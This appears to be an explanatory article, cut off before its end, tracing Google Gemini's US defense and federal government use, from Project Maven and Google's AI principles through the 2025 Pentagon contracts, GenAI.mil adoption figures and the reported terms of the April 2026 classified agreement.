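# Google Gemini in US defense and government work

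## From Project Maven to the July 2025 Pentagon contract

Gemini is a family of Google AI models that take in text, images, audio, video and computer code and reply mostly in text. Customers can also set them up as "agents" that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops the models, and a subsidiary called Google Public Sector sells them to governments. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has been a customer since July 2025. Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War. People inside and outside Google have argued since before Gemini existed about whether the company should do this kind of work and who should decide how the military uses the technology.

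The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon office that buys AI and spreads its use through the department. Its 2025 contract with Google is an other transaction agreement, a type of contract for prototypes that is exempt from many federal procurement rules. The contract's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it. The amount the government has committed, or "obligated", can be far less. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and classified work starts at level 6.

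### Google's rules on military work

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes. The exact scope of that condition is uncertain because the reports come from press accounts rather than a published contract.

The first open fight came over Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's part, as Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal article on how the Pentagon buys AI, describes it, was software that labeled what the camera saw: a car, a building, a person. One potential use of such labels is to help human operators choose targets for drone strikes. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. (Trope dates the letter to 2019, which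 is a year late.)

The signatories wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that her assurance ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to assist in those same tasks. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

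The protesting employees got part of what they wanted, as Google let the contract run but declined to seek follow-on work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, presents this as a victory for the staff, several of whom had resigned. Trope puts more weight on procurement law. Defense contracts normally oblige a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and a company that stops damages the performance record that agencies consult before awarding further contracts. The Maven contract is not public, so Trope can only say that Google probably had no right to cancel. The two accounts are compatible, since the protest prevented a renewal but probably could not have ended the existing contract early.

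Google did not leave defense. Pichai wrote that the company was not developing AI for weapons but would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas." According to Trope, over the next three years this work included spotting corrosion on Navy ships from drone images, supporting Air Force aircraft maintenance, supplying cloud security to the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies) and taking a share of a large CIA cloud contract. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit said in 2019 that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project, and did not consider Google's withdrawal typical of Silicon Valley.

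The revolt's more lasting result was a set of AI Principles, which Google published in 2018 with a list of applications it would not pursue. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes the weapons entry, which covered any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. Another entry ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, according to Nolan's summary in Fortune (2026).

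The pledge was already less than the petitioners had asked for. The phrase "principal purpose" left much room for a general-purpose model, which has no principal purpose of that kind, and "directly" left room for software that helps an analyst who helps a commander. It was debatable whether the pledge covered image labeling like Maven's. Still, it ruled out some products for every customer, even where the law allowed them.

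In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the 2018 pledge not to build weapons. The new text has no list of excluded uses. It commits the company to appropriate human oversight and to alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The revised principles allow Google to build a lawful weapon if Google judges the human oversight to be appropriate.

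The change has since reached DeepMind's own work. In July 2026 Google appointed Amina Al Sherif as field chief technology officer for AI and defense. Her job includes connecting DeepMind's research with defense and national security applications, according to *Google Names Amina Al Sherif Field CTO for AI & Defense* (Jamison, 2026). That role is hard to reconcile with the reported 2014 condition, at least if the condition was meant to last.

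### The July 2025 awards

Five months after the revision, on July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to four American AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award the month before. The stated aim was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", and the office's chief, Doug Matty, spoke of the "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence, business and enterprise systems.

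The word "agentic" is important because an agent can act on a plan. In the example from Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, a chatbot can plan a trip, while an agent can also book it with the traveler's credit card. The military had by then tried agents on staff work. It severely restricted, but did not quite prohibit, any project that would let software use lethal force without human authorization. The announcement did not specify which missions the CDAO had in mind for the four companies.

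Besides these contracts, the CDAO was supplying generative models through an Army workspace and existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. So by 2025 the Pentagon was using other companies' language models in the program Google had left in 2018.

Google's account of the deal is mostly about infrastructure. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, lists the company's specialized AI chips, its data centers across the continental United States and Agentspace, a product for running AI agents inside an organization. The announcement does not mention Gemini by name, but it does mention that Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can run cut off from the internet, had recently received Impact Level 6 authorization, on top of an earlier Top Secret one. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts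 for AI tools* dates the Level 6 approval to June 2025. Google therefore had somewhere to host classified work well before April 2026, but it had no agreement on terms until then, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for such work.

#### What $200 million means

Google's award, number HQ0883-25-9-0013, was a fixed-amount prototype agreement "with a value of $200,000,000", according to the Pentagon's contract notice, reproduced by HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts. The same notice lists $1,999,998 as obligated at signing, or 1 percent of that ceiling. The government had the option to spend the rest, but Breaking Defense noted at the time that it was not guaranteed to spend it all.

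Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI's award also had about $2 million committed, less than the company's $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command staff on its platform. Even at full value, the four awards would have totaled $800 million, while OpenAI alone reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025. A foothold with a very large customer is a better explanation for why these companies signed than the direct income. Google benefited from that foothold within months, when the Pentagon chose Gemini for its new GenAI.mil site in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025).

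The contract almost certainly lasts two years, though the records appear to conflict. HigherGov's entry has the agreement running from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027, while the Pentagon's notice gives an estimated completion date of July 2026. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes all four awards as two-year contracts, and The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives the same duration for OpenAI's. The July 2026 date was estimated at signing, probably for the work the first $2 million was to fund.

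How much the Pentagon later spent is harder to establish. HigherGov's entry for Google, last changed in August 2025, still lists $1,999,998, marked as fully funded, and does not show the remaining $198 million. The $2 million is best read as a minimum, because later payments may not appear in open public records. Other transaction agreements fall outside the main federal procurement regulation, so, Poulson explains, they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. The older database that did include them began redirecting visitors in February 2026 to a site where the records require a login.

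It is also unclear whether the classified agreement of April 2026 is part of this contract. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a spokesperson called the deal an extension of an existing agreement from November. If the original agreement dates from November, it may be separate from the July 2025 award, and the ceiling and end date above may not apply to the classified work.

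The prototype award is a small part of what the Pentagon pays Google. SAM Daily (2025), which republishes federal procurement notices, lists a $46.8 million award to Google Public Sector in September 2025 under a separate multi-supplier cloud contract. That is more than 23 times the sum committed to the AI prototype two months earlier. The purpose is given only in an attachment, so the notice doesn't show whether any of the money went on AI. HigherGov describes a smaller order under the same cloud contract, worth up to $3.7 million, as buying Google cloud services at several Impact Levels, up to level 6 ("Secret").

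### What the contract papers contain

For more than a year, the public knew about the 2025 deals only from announcements. In September 2026, The Intercept published an account of more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit that uses litigation and records requests to reduce risks from AI and biotechnology, helped with the case. The papers cover the original July 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. The details of Google's agreement below come from The Intercept's description and quotations.

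The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Much of the rest of the agreements covers an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for its own uses of AI, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy and briefings on how well their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google's agreement calls for it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

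Some of the duties sound more like consulting than software. Google is to brief the Pentagon on the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings, and to lead several seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, talking through a simulated crisis. The companies also forecast the risks of the next generation of models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise".

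In a passage common to all four contracts and directly relevant to weapons, the Pentagon said it hoped the collaboration would allow "iterative refinement" of the models for real problems "in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

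Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the terms have company engineers working "in lockstep" with the department to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". "In lockstep" is a fair description, since briefings, exercises and repeated refinement of models involve a much closer working relationship than a software license does. Her description of the systems' purpose is an inference. The quoted contract language mentions intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, but not targeting or killing. "Autonomous systems" could mean armed drones, unarmed drones or programs that defend a network. The blacked-out deliverables might confirm or contradict her inference.

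Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to the risk forecasts because she believes companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the dangers of their own products. She argues that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have focused on risks that make the companies look good, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessment. The contract supports her premise, since it assigns the forecasting to the suppliers, but the published passages do not show whether the Pentagon relies on those forecasts alone. The arrangement also has some merit, because the people who build a model often learn of its faults first, which gives a buyer good reason to ask them.

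The Intercept also observes that none of the released Google or xAI papers has an oversight section, whereas OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", which is redacted in full. This comparison makes Google look worse than it should, because it sets an early prototype contract beside a later amendment governing work on classified networks. The government had not yet released Google's equivalent of that amendment.

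The released documents also may not all be final versions. The OpenAI papers included a clause asking for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom refuse a military request. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the clause. None of the released documents was marked as a draft, and the request for them had asked only for final contracts. Nobody has reported a similar clause in Google's papers or challenged their authenticity, and Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract. But if the Pentagon did release the wrong version of OpenAI's agreement, the other companies' documents need to be checked against the signed copies before anyone relies on their exact wording.

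## Gemini in daily use through the 47-cent offer and GenAI.mil

The July 2025 contract was for prototypes. Gemini reached ordinary government employees later, through a price agreement for the whole federal government in August 2025 and the opening of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI site, that December.

### The 47-cent agreement

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for other federal agencies. Under its OneGov program, it negotiates one set of terms with a software supplier, and any agency can then order on those terms. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a sales page from the reseller Carahsoft, describes this as treating the government as a single customer instead of negotiating with each agency separately.

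On August 21, 2025, GSA and Google announced a OneGov price of $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini for Government, regardless of how many people work at the agency. At that price, 500 agencies would pay Google a total of $235. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for $1 per agency earlier that month, according to FedScoop's *Google's 'Gemini for Government' offers AI platform to federal agencies*. Google's offer was the cheapest of the three, but the 53-cent difference is symbolic.

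Dahut (2025), in *Introducing 'Gemini for Government'*, lists what the package includes besides a chatbot: search across an agency's own data, image and video generation, the research and note-taking tool NotebookLM, ready-made agents for research and idea generation, and tools employees can use to build their own agents. Administrators control who may use which agents.

On security, GSA cited Google Cloud's FedRAMP High authorization. FedRAMP is the program that approves cloud services for federal use, and High is its strictest level. A Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the individual features had this authorization at launch, but that the company was still working out compliance for the new platform as a whole.

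The main argument for such a low price is that it speeds adoption. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told agencies to give language models to every employee who could benefit from them, and at 47 cents no agency can object to the cost. FedScoop's sources thought the low prices were also meant to push officials to approve AI tools faster. A central agreement also gives GSA bargaining power, because a supplier that refuses its terms risks losing many customers at once, and GSA had several competing suppliers to choose from.

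In September 2026, GSA said OneGov had saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). This figure is hard to interpret because a discount saves money only if the buyer would otherwise have paid the higher price, and many agencies would probably not have bought AI tools for their whole staff at list price.

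The worry is that by the time the 47-cent price ends, employees will have learned one company's tools, built agents with them and connected them to agency databases. The agency must then pay what the supplier asks or redo much of that work. Google may have more to gain from this than OpenAI or Anthropic, since it already had a large federal cloud business and the same deal takes 20 percent off the list price of its cloud services. Dahut, who runs Google Public Sector, presents the platform as open because agencies can add agents from other companies or write their own. That helps, but agents that run inside Google's platform still depend on it. A better safeguard is GSA's USAi site, where agencies can try several companies' models before they buy.

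#### When the offer ended

GSA announced the offer as "valid through 2026", while the reseller Carahsoft advertised the price only through September 30, 2026. Carahsoft's date was correct. In mid-September, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) reported that Gemini was the only OneGov deal still due to expire at the end of that month. GSA may well have meant the government's 2026 fiscal year, which ended on September 30.

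Google then extended the deal twice, first to November 15, 2026 and then to February 28, 2027. Will describes the second as an extension of the existing deal, which suggests the 47-cent price still applies. Google declined to comment.

Google's competitors now charge agencies according to how much they use. OpenAI's new agreement runs through 2028 and charges by consumption, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic's gives agencies 40 percent off usage charges based on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. If Google does the same after February, the agencies that use Gemini most will face the largest increase. The concern about dependence is still untested in Google's case, but the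 competitors' deals show that near-free access was an introductory price.

#### Civilian agencies

GSA's announcement and FedScoop's reports don't include the number of agencies that ordered Gemini at 47 cents. In *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (2026), Will reported that the Department of Health and Human Services already uses Gemini for government services, a set of agents for administrative tasks. Will also reported that Google opened it to other agencies as a preview in October 2026. Google is also a technology partner for America.gov, the administration's AI site for public services. Dahut said at the same event that Gemini had "powered flight readiness and astronaut safety" for Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, but didn't explain what the software did. Any of this work could be under contracts other than the 47-cent offer.

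GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, said there that his agency was nearly able to claim a million hours of work saved in its first year. That is about 480 people working full-time for a year. Forst credited "the things that we're doing" in general, so the figure doesn't show how much time Gemini saved.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Gemini for Government as its only model. About three million people are allowed to use it, including service members, civilian employees and contractors. They need a common access card (the department's identity card) and a computer on the department's nonclassified network, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*.

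Some employees mistook the first pop-up invitation for a cybersecurity test, but posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon made clear that it was real. In a memo the same day, Hegseth told staff to start using the site immediately and to make AI part of their "battle rhythm every single day", according to a summary by Arroyo (2025) in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*. A little over a week later, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported mixed reactions and many questions. Users complained about a lack of training, and some found it hard to balance the software's output against their own judgment, according to a summary in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Five of the six military branches nevertheless made GenAI.mil their preferred AI system. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*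 notes that the Coast Guard kept its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

The site works at Impact Level 5, so staff may not enter anything classified. At the launch, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of organizational, intelligence and warfighting uses. Six months later he described the site's typical user as "the average employee".

It is unclear which contract pays for Gemini on GenAI.mil. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) does not name one. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* mentions the CDAO's contracts with four AI companies but does not connect them to the site's costs. Candidates include the July 2025 prototype award, the OneGov agreement (which covers a product with the same name), the Pentagon's existing cloud contract with Google, and the "existing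 agreement from November" that a Google spokesperson reportedly mentioned in 2026. An agreement signed a few weeks before the launch would fit well, but that is a guess based on the dates.

### How a task runs through the site

Michael's example of a useful task is drafting the annual report to Congress. A staff member opens GenAI.mil, uploads last year's report and this year's supporting papers, and asks for a draft. The site has a green banner with a reminder of what users may and may not share.

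The Pentagon's release names two techniques that help Gemini answer such a request. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the request. The draft can then draw on those documents as well as the model's training. Grounding in Google Search does the same with public web pages, which helps with recent events. The draft comes with a reminder to double-check it, and the staff member corrects it and passes it on.

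According to the release, grounding in Google Search ensures that outputs are reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are false statements that sound plausible. It is reasonable to claim that grounding reduces hallucinations, though the release gives no figures. But grounding does not ensure reliability. A model can still misread a passage or leave out an important one, and a web search cannot confirm an internal budget figure, so the on-screen reminder to double-check is better guidance.

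On March 10, 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff automate part of their recurring work, such as an annual report. Users describe a task in ordinary language and get an agent that carries out its steps, without any programming. Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*, gives the examples of drafting notes to read before a meeting, writing up action items from a call, preparing award nominations and breaking a project into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* adds after-action reports, memos based on sensitive images and small applications for analyzing financial data. Users can share their agents with colleagues.

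They built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and ran 1.1 million sessions with them, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2026). A session is one use of one agent by one person, so the average was fewer than 11 sessions per agent. A popular agent may account for thousands of sessions, so many others must have had very little use, and some were probably experiments. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much work they do. The official put current use at about 180,000 sessions a week, on a site that had more than a million users by then, so agents were still a small part of what people did there.

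### Counting the users

Officials have announced increasingly large user totals for GenAI.mil. In July 2026 the site had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September it had more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Yet only a day earlier, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) had given 1.7 million as the number who had ever used it. Much of the confusion comes from mixing different kinds of counts. The June figure below is from *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

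| Date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | 80,000 | Staff using any generative AI | Harper |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Different people since the launch | DefenseScoop |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Personnel using the site, no period given | SOAA |
| June 12, 2026 | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", in Michael's words | DefenseScoop |
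| July 2, 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users, no period given | Kelley |
| September 22, 2026 | 1.7 million | People who have ever used the site | Harper |
| September 22, 2026 | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Harper |
| Late September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, explained in September that the 80,000 figure referred to people using generative AI when the second Trump administration arrived, on "homebrew" models from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory. Michael dated it to December 2025. On either account it describes the time before GenAI.mil, but it is often misread. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026), for example, treats it as the number of people on the site at its launch. The jump to 1.5 million shows how many people gained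 a tool and tried it, not that the site started slowly. The site grew fastest at the start, since Kelly reports that it passed one million users in just over a month, while Hegseth was telling everyone to log in.

Michael was almost certainly wrong that 1.5 million people used the site "every day". Three months later, when the total number of users was larger, Mazol put the number of near-daily users at about half a million. That is roughly one in six of the people allowed to use the site, which is still a lot for software less than a year old.

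The 2 million figure is harder to explain, because a week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the site. Mazol's total matches the one from July, so he may have been quoting an old figure. The weekly figure might also count the same person several times, for instance once for each model. Without a definition from the Pentagon, Mazol's half a million is the most useful estimate of regular use, although he too gave it as an approximation.

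### Gemini's share since August 2026

Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok model family, which the site offers through Starshield AI. Both have Impact Level 5 clearance, like Gemini. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that OpenAI's model was expected in early July. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over limits on military use prevented it.

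An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", a concern the 47-cent offer also raises. Having several models also lets staff compare answers, which the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls getting "a first, second and third opinion". Users may find it harder to move agents they built in Google's Agent Designer than to switch chatbots, so Google probably keeps some advantage from having been first.

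The Pentagon has not broken down its user totals by model. Totals through the end of August are effectively totals for Gemini, but the September figures cover all three models, so Gemini's share of them is unknown.

The growth in use also worries Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He told the conference that Harper covered that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants staff to use models of the right size for each job, to save computing power. If they do, small, cheap models could take over some routine work, and a falling share for the largest models would not mean that users were unhappy with them.

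### What is known about quality

The Pentagon's public statements about GenAI.mil are mostly about usage. They include no pre-release test results, measured time savings or error rates. Impact Level 5 certification covers data protection, not whether answers are correct.

Two days after the launch, ClearanceJobs (2025) wrote that an assessment was needed but nobody was doing one. Purtilo, an expert it interviewed, thought the Pentagon could offer a valuable case study and would miss an opportunity if it did not examine the effects in detail. Michael has since said that the department does case studies, which he described as identifying what people use the site for so that other offices can do the same. This is a sensible way to spread a tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool is accurate in those uses.

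Michael also made the best-known claim about time savings, saying that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time could take five. He was speaking as an imaginary employee discovering the tool, and he did not name a report or say whether the five hours included checking it. A large saving on a first draft is believable, but a fortyfold saving on a finished report would need evidence, because checking a long document against its sources takes time no matter how quickly it was drafted.

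Another official, Jacob Glassman, described an actual case in which he asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil and told them to "do the best you can" (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that Glassman did not identify the report and concludes that the quality of the work is still uncertain. Readers in Congress would be better judges of the report than the team that wrote it, but nobody has reported asking them.

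The tool is appealing for this job because Congress requires so many reports from the Pentagon. The number rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to government figures that Rogelberg cites. Some of these reports may get little attention, but Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department, so an invented figure in one could do more harm than a clumsy sentence in a job description.

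When asked about mistakes, Michael said there is "risk in everything" and that the site has guardrails and written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which employees can also misuse. The comparison works for misconduct, such as looking up forbidden material, but not as well for errors, because a browser shows pages other people wrote, while Gemini writes new text that an employee may submit as official work.

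Training has lagged behind use. In the spring, when GenAI.mil had about 1.2 million users, about 26,000 employees had completed AI training, according to *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. By June, Michael said, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waitlist. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a task force the Pentagon has set up to place technical experts in units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, and help them fit the tools into their work. Even so, most people using Gemini at the Pentagon by mid-2026 had probably learned it on their own.

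## The April 2026 classified agreement and the case for it

GenAI.mil is an unclassified site, so putting Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks took a separate agreement, which Google signed on April 27, 2026. By then the Pentagon was demanding that AI suppliers let it use their models for anything the law allows, and it had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing.

### The "any lawful use" demand

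AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, and these can forbid legal uses. In a January 9 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the acquisition office to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He argued that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend).

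Anthropic had faced this demand before the memo made it general. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

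On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier's products from defense work.

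Hegseth issued two designations under separate laws, and the courts have split over them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. It rests on a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

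Each court could be right about its own statute, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But they disagree about free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent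 of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

When Google signed in April, Lin had temporarily blocked one designation, but the appeals court had just declined to suspend the other. Google could therefore see what a refusal might cost, since Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the government's measures took full effect. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, later described the choice facing whichever company replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

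Google has not publicly given this as its reason. It might have avoided the problem by staying out of classified work, but it already supplied Gemini and cloud services to the Pentagon, so it had business to lose.

### Google's terms, as reported

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the agreement. The wording that follows comes from an April 28 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, which cited a person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Of the accounts, only Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* describes a source as being inside Google. The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify the report at the time.

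A Pentagon official and Google both confirmed the deal to Bloomberg, and Google added that it included API access. An unnamed source, possibly the same official, confirmed the "all lawful use" standard for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Accounts of the exact language on surveillance, weapons, vetoes and safety filters still rely on The Information's report.

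The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to PYMNTS's *Google Signs Pentagon Deal to Provide AI for Sensitive Government Use* (2026). The phrase covers all work on classified networks, from mission planning to weapons targeting, as long as it is legal.

**Surveillance and weapons.** The parties agree that the system is not meant, and "should not be used", for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". In contracts, "should" normally makes a recommendation, while "shall" creates a duty. Experts told Nolan that the provision places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The qualification about human oversight weakens it further, and may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the provision does not even recommend against domestic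 mass surveillance that has "appropriate" human oversight.

The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. This clause was probably a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Michael had complained in a court declaration that an arrangement Anthropic described in negotiations would have required the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The clause applies only to lawful decisions, but the reported wording leaves open who settles a disagreement about what is lawful.

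Google must adjust its safety filters, which block some requests and answers, when the government asks. Filters designed for the public can obstruct legitimate official work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. But Google's obligation appears to go well beyond such cases. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it.

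An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Google says it provides API access to its "commercial models, including on Google infrastructure", which suggests that the Pentagon gets much the same Gemini as other customers rather than a version trained for weapons. The Pentagon can build the model into its own planning or analysis tools, and Google may then have little idea what the model is doing. Anthropic could not see the prompts the Pentagon sent to Claude, and Google has not said whether it can see those sent to Gemini on classified networks.

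### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI reached its classified agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Point | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and oversight protocols |
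| Domestic surveillance | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight | "Shall not be intentionally used", including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight; includes target selection | "Will not" independently direct them where law or policy requires human control |
| Safety filters | Google adjusts them on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
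| Deployment | API, including on Google infrastructure | Cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
| Intelligence agencies | Not reported | The NSA and similar Pentagon agencies need a new agreement |

OpenAI's surveillance terms are clearly stronger. The company added the "shall not" wording on March 2, after users and staff objected to the original deal. The mention of purchased data closes a gap, because agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, according to legal experts who spoke to Nolan.

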